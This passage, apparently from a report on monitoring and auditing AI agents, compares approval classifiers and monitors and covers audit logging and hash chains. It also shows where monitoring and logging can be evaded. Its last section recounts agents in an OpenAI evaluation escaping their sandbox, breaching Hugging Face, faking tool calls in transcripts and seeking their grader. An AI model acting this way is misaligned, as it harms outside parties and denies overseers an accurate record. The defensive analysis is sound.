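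Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the request is ambiguous or the classifier has too little information about the user's environment.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, in which a separate agent takes over the user's approvals at the edge of the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewing agent approves about 99% of the actions it receives. *Auto-review* notes that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary. If the sandbox already gave the accounts agent access to every client's folder, the reviewer wouldn't check which client's invoice the agent opened.

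### Auto mode compared with Tether

Sistla and colleagues compared auto mode with Tether, their monitor that checks a command's observed effects against a formal policy. They used an open-source implementation of auto mode running on Claude Sonnet 5, first with its default rules and then with the text of Tether's policy added. Each monitor checked the same 344 adversarial and 1,590 harmless sessions from two benchmarks:

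| Monitor | Adversarial sessions caught | Harmless sessions wrongly blocked | Wrongly blocked in MonitoringBenchHonest | Wrongly blocked in LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, default | 91.6% | 9.7% | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with the policy | 89.2% | 3.5% | 14.7% | 1.7% |
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 5.0% |

By default, auto mode's false alarms were mostly blocked file edits that the task explicitly allowed. The written policy reduced these, but the model applied it inconsistently and sometimes allowed requests to hosts not on the policy's list. The model also missed harmful behaviour inside scripts, and its verdict on a session could change between runs.

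The comparison favours Tether, because Sistla and colleagues built it, wrote the policy and tested only sessions that Tether could trace and model. A language model should have its greatest advantage in the sessions they left out, where a reviewer has to understand the content. The results are good evidence that a model enforces a list of permitted hosts less reliably than ordinary software does, but they don't show which monitor would prevent more harm in a company's daily work.

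### What a block means when attacks are rare

Because attacks are rare, even Tether's blocks would mostly be false alarms. The same calculation works for any check. Let p be the share of sessions that are harmful, r the share of harmful sessions that a check blocks, and f the share of harmless sessions that it blocks. The chance that a blocked session is harmful is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If one session in 1,000 is harmful, a check with full recall (r = 1) and a false-positive rate of 4.7% blocks about 48 sessions in every 1,000, of which one is harmful, or about 2%. These are the expected results for all three monitors at the rates that Sistla and colleagues measured:

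| Monitor | Harmful sessions blocked per 1,000 | Harmless sessions blocked per 1,000 | Share of blocks that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, default | 0.92 | 97 | 0.9% |
| Auto mode with the policy | 0.89 | 35 | 2.5% |
| Tether | 1 | 47 | 2.1% |

The one-in-1,000 rate is an assumption. If one session in 100 were harmful, about 18% of Tether's blocks would be correct. At one in 1,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the blocks to be correct.

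If the accounts office sends all 48 blocked sessions to a clerk, the clerk should approve 47 of them, or 98%. That is close to the approval rate among Claude Code users, and the clerk would have the same reason to stop reading. If the clerk refused only 13.6% of the dangerous requests, as the paid testers did, the two checks together would stop only 13.6% of the harmful sessions, even though the software had flagged them all. It is better to return most blocked calls to the agent, as auto mode does, and send the clerk only those that need a decision.

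### Combining rules and judgement

A reviewer can consider what a task is for and what the data means, which fixed rules can't do. At Anthropic, someone once asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control, but auto mode detected the mismatch. In the accounts office, a rule that accepts any Northwind invoice would let February's through, but a reviewer who has read the clerk's request would know the clerk wanted March's.

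The reviewer has to receive the relevant content. If the invoice template is inside the project folder, auto mode would let the agent change the bank account number without a check by the classifier. A company could add a rule that sends changes to payment details, with the old and new text, for review.

Fixed rules should run before the model and refuse anything that is never acceptable, such as sending the payroll to an outside address. The model should not be able to overrule a refusal, because the rule would then be only as reliable as the model. Rules can also allow routine calls whose targets they can fully verify, which leaves fewer calls for the model to judge. For the rest, the harness should give the model the resolved file and the source of each argument, with any text from outsiders marked as data. This would supply some of the information that auto mode's classifier doesn't receive,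 but it would also expose the model to more text that an attacker might influence.

Adding a second check that can also block sessions raises the false-positive rate, because a harmless session blocked by either check counts as a false alarm. With false-positive rates of 4.7% and 3.5%, the combined rate could be as high as 8.2%. Letting the model override some of the first check's refusals would reduce this rate, but some harmful sessions would then get through. The company should therefore allow such overrides only for actions it can undo.

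In the invoice job, the fixed rules would refer the call for review because `billing@northwind.example` isn't in the register. A second model could find that the saved email resembles an ordinary request to change the billing address, but it couldn't verify that the address belongs to Northwind. Nobody can recall an outgoing email once it is sent, so the harness should refer the call to the clerk, who can phone Northwind on the number in the register.

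## What must be recorded so that an audit can reconstruct access?

Suppose the clerk phones Northwind, confirms the new address and approves the email. Three months later, Northwind complains that an outsider has seen its invoice. An auditor has to find out which file the agent sent, who received it and why the agent chose that address. By then somebody may have replaced the PDF, deleted the saved email or rewritten the policy, so the auditor depends on what the company's software recorded at the time.

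### One complete log entry

A full entry for the call might look like this, with invented identifiers:

| Field | Entry for the invoice email | Question the auditor can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested tool and arguments | `send_email`, with `billing@northwind.example` and the path of the March PDF | What did the model ask for? |
| Resolved target and its stable identity | File number 402718 on disk 2, with a hash of its contents; one external mailbox | Which file was it, if the path now leads to another? |
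| Source of each argument | Address from the saved email (call 3); path from the folder listing (call 2) | Who chose the recipient? |
| Policy version and verdict | Version 14, rule 3: ask. The clerk approved at 10:42:16 UTC. | Did that day's rules permit the call, and who approved it? |
| Credential used | Mail token 88, issued to this session | Whose permission did the call use? |
| Observed effect | The mail server accepted one message at 10:42:19 UTC and gave it an identifier | Did the invoice leave the company? |
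| Links | Request 5107, call 4, preceded by call 3; no child calls | What led to this call, and what did it start? |

To identify a file on Linux, the record needs both its inode number and a hash of its contents. Renaming a file doesn't change its inode number, but a program can overwrite the contents without changing the number, and Linux can reuse the number after the file is deleted. For a message's recipient, the best available identity is often the mailbox or server that accepted the message, which doesn't establish who read it.

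The credential field identifies the agent behind a request only if no other agent uses the same credential. Before July 2026, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for an internal package service, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had made a request.

The harness should log the request and verdict before a call runs, then add the effect to the same entry afterwards. If it writes the whole entry at the end, a crash after an email is sent but before the entry is written can leave no record of the email. Logging the request first means the auditor will find an entry with no effect after such a crash and know which call to investigate.

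### Joining the transcript to the effects

For `sh month_end.sh`, the harness's transcript contains one line of shell and whatever the script printed. The operating system's record of effects contains the invoices that the script renamed and the connections it opened, but not the request that led to them. The company can join the two records in five steps:

1. When the clerk's request arrives, the harness creates a trace identifier for it. Each tool call gets its own identifier and a reference to its parent.
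2. When a call starts a process, the harness records the process number and start time. It needs both because the operating system reuses process numbers.
3. A tracer in the kernel records the files, connections and child processes of each process.
4. The auditor matches the two records on process number and start time, then follows the child processes.
5. For a request to another machine, the harness sends the trace identifier along. If the remote service doesn't record it, the auditor has to match something else that both sides kept, such as the mail server's message identifier.

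Programs that the agent runs can change an identifier passed to them as ordinary text, so the kernel's process records are stronger evidence. When one long-running process serves several calls, matching its activity to a particular call also becomes ambiguous, so the tool itself has to record which call it was handling.

Whole-system provenance applies the kernel's part of this method to the entire machine. The kernel records every flow of data between processes, files and network connections as a graph. An auditor can trace backwards from the outgoing email to the files it may contain, or forwards from a payroll file to everything that may contain part of it. The graph includes programs that the harness didn't start, such as a scheduled job that runs a script the agent left behind.

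Its weakness is over-approximation, which also limited Tether. If a mail program has opened 400 invoices since morning, every later message appears to depend on all of them. The harness's log can narrow this to the one invoice that belonged to the call.

### What the common format covers

Many monitoring tools use formats from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a link to a parent span. The clerk's request could be recorded as an `invoke_agent` span with an `execute_tool` span beneath it for each tool call.

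OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that generated the response. None of the fields it requires or recommends for an agent invocation records the resolved file, the source of an argument, the policy verdict or the credential. A company can add these under its own names, but another vendor's software won't be able to interpret them. Recording the conversation's content is optional, so a default installation may keep a timeline of calls without the email that explains them.

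An auditor also has to check which kind of span contains a tool call. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a model call covers a reply that requests a tool, but it doesn't prove that the tool ran.

OpenTelemetry marks its generative AI conventions as in development. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed them. For example, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and version 1.39 added conventions for MCP. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry also says existing software should not switch versions by default, so two agents in one company may use different names for the same field. Each entry should therefore state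 which version it follows.

### A firewall that keeps its own log

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that checks tool calls and records its decisions. Aegis modifies the libraries an agent uses to communicate with its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, Aegis pauses the agent and sends the call to a gateway. The gateway first extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. It then compares the text with 22 patterns for known dangers, such as attacks on databases or references to password files. Finally, it applies the company's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, who has five minutes to answer.

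Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that Yuan and colleagues assembled from known techniques. It also blocked six of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries containing "or" conditions that resembled an attack. The median delay was about 8 milliseconds. The attack result is weak evidence that Aegis would block new attacks, because its patterns and the tests draw on the same known categories. The patterns also can't distinguish Northwind's real address from an impostor's.

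The log records the decision, the arguments and any human review. For the invoice, it would supply the first and fourth fields of the entry. The auditor would still need the mail server's record to establish what the tool then did. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis doesn't cover calls made outside the libraries it modifies, so a script that contacts the mail server directly would leave no entry in the log.

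### What a hash chain can reveal

Aegis links its entries in a hash chain. Each entry's hash is computed from its own data and the hash before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(dataₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. A chain for the invoice might contain three entries, shown here with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Data | Previous hash | Own hash |
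|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent read the saved email | 0000 | 3a91 |
| 2 | The clerk approved `send_email` to `billing@northwind.example` | 3a91 | 7c1e |
| 3 | The mail server accepted the message | 7c1e | e452 |

If someone later changes the address in entry 2, its hash becomes b90a, which no longer matches the 7c1e stored in entry 3. A forger could hide the change by recomputing the hashes of entries 2 and 3. Aegis makes this harder by signing each entry with a secret key, as long as the forger can't use that key. The company can also regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. The final hash of a rewritten chain would then differ from the outside copy, e452. The outside copy also reveals a deletion at the end of the chain, which would otherwise go unnoticed because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves.

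A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If a shell command sends a second email without passing through the harness, the three entries still match. The auditor can find the gap only by comparing the chain with an independent record, such as the mail server's list of sent messages. The chain also cannot show whether an entry was true when it was logged.

### Secrets, retention and the law

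A log with full arguments and tool results is a second copy of the company's confidential data, and more people can often read the log than the original. The log should record an access token's identifier, never the token itself. A hash of a document is usually enough to establish which version the agent used. Hashing an email address does little to hide it, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and compare the results. A keyed hash prevents this because computing it requires a secret key.

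If an entry in a hash chain contains the text of the saved email, deleting that text later breaks the chain. The company can avoid this by keeping the text in a separate encrypted store from the start and putting only its keyed hash in the chain. It can then delete the text when the retention period ends, and the remaining entries will still verify. The auditor loses the contents but can still establish that the agent read an email before it chose the address.

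Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period, which must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

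Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring of individuals, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. An agent that only emails invoices probably isn't high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act describes the purpose of the logs but mostly doesn't specify which fields to record, so a company could comply without recording, for example, the source of each argument. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short for a complaint about an annual invoice.

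### Why rerunning the model may not help

Rerunning the agent may not show the auditor why it chose the address, because the model may write a different one. Models usually pick each word partly at random. Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, and OpenTelemetry describes a repeat as only "more likely" with the same seed. Small differences in how the provider's computers group and round calculations can change a word, and every later word depends on it. The provider may also have replaced the model, or somebody may have edited the client's folder.

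Replaying the recorded output is more reliable. The harness disables the tools so that nothing takes effect, then reruns its checks on the original tool calls and results from the log. With the same policy version and a copy of the customer register from that day, a fixed rule should give the same verdict. If it doesn't, either the record is incomplete or the software has changed. The replay can't explain why the model chose that address, but many fresh runs on the recorded conversation could show how often the model picks it, provided the model is still available.

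### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, but these didn't show which model was responsible.

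The connection came from values that appeared in both companies' records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. In its investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's package service.

OpenAI then let three outside investigators work on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of an unauthorised message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

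| Question | What the records supported | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the messages? | The investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact tool call | The transcripts lacked somewhat less than a tenth of the agents' activity on the board |
| When did each action happen? | Start and end times, plus estimates checked against 20 exact times | The exact time of most actions |
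| Did the recorded commands run? | At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had faked | Whether subtler fakes escaped notice |
| Did agents alter the message board? | They tried, and the investigators saw no success | Agents had administrator access by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July |
| Why did many agents stop at once on 12 July? | They stopped at around 01:30 UTC | The cause |

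OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and it contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The later, nearly complete set came from a simpler search for every evaluation run in the period that mentioned the message board. When agents share a resource, an auditor should therefore start with all records that involve it. The later set still lacked some activity because resets of the agents' environments had erased it, a loss METR puts at 3–4%.

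The faked tool calls are the clearest case of a transcript that doesn't match what happened. In one test, the transcript contained a command that should have printed "REAL", but the result was "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command had run instead. The fakes investigators found were small and obvious, and the steps that prepared them were visible in the transcripts. But after those steps, the transcript no longer proved which commands had run. An independent record of processes, kept where the agents couldn't change it, could have provided that proof.

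OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use a record other than those transcripts, which neither report establishes.

In some cases, OpenAI concludes that it found no evidence of an event. For example, agents had planted a substitute software image in the package service, and OpenAI found no evidence that another workload had fetched or run it. This finding is convincing if the service logged every download and the agents couldn't edit that log, but much weaker if either condition fails. An auditor should therefore identify which record would have contained the event.

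The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning, which an effect record never contains. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 appeared to be seeking information about the program that would score their work. But the investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. There was too much text to read by hand, so METR used other AI agents to classify it. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR could not rule out that they had been deceptive.

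After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the activity, so the investigators also couldn't rerun it to test an explanation.
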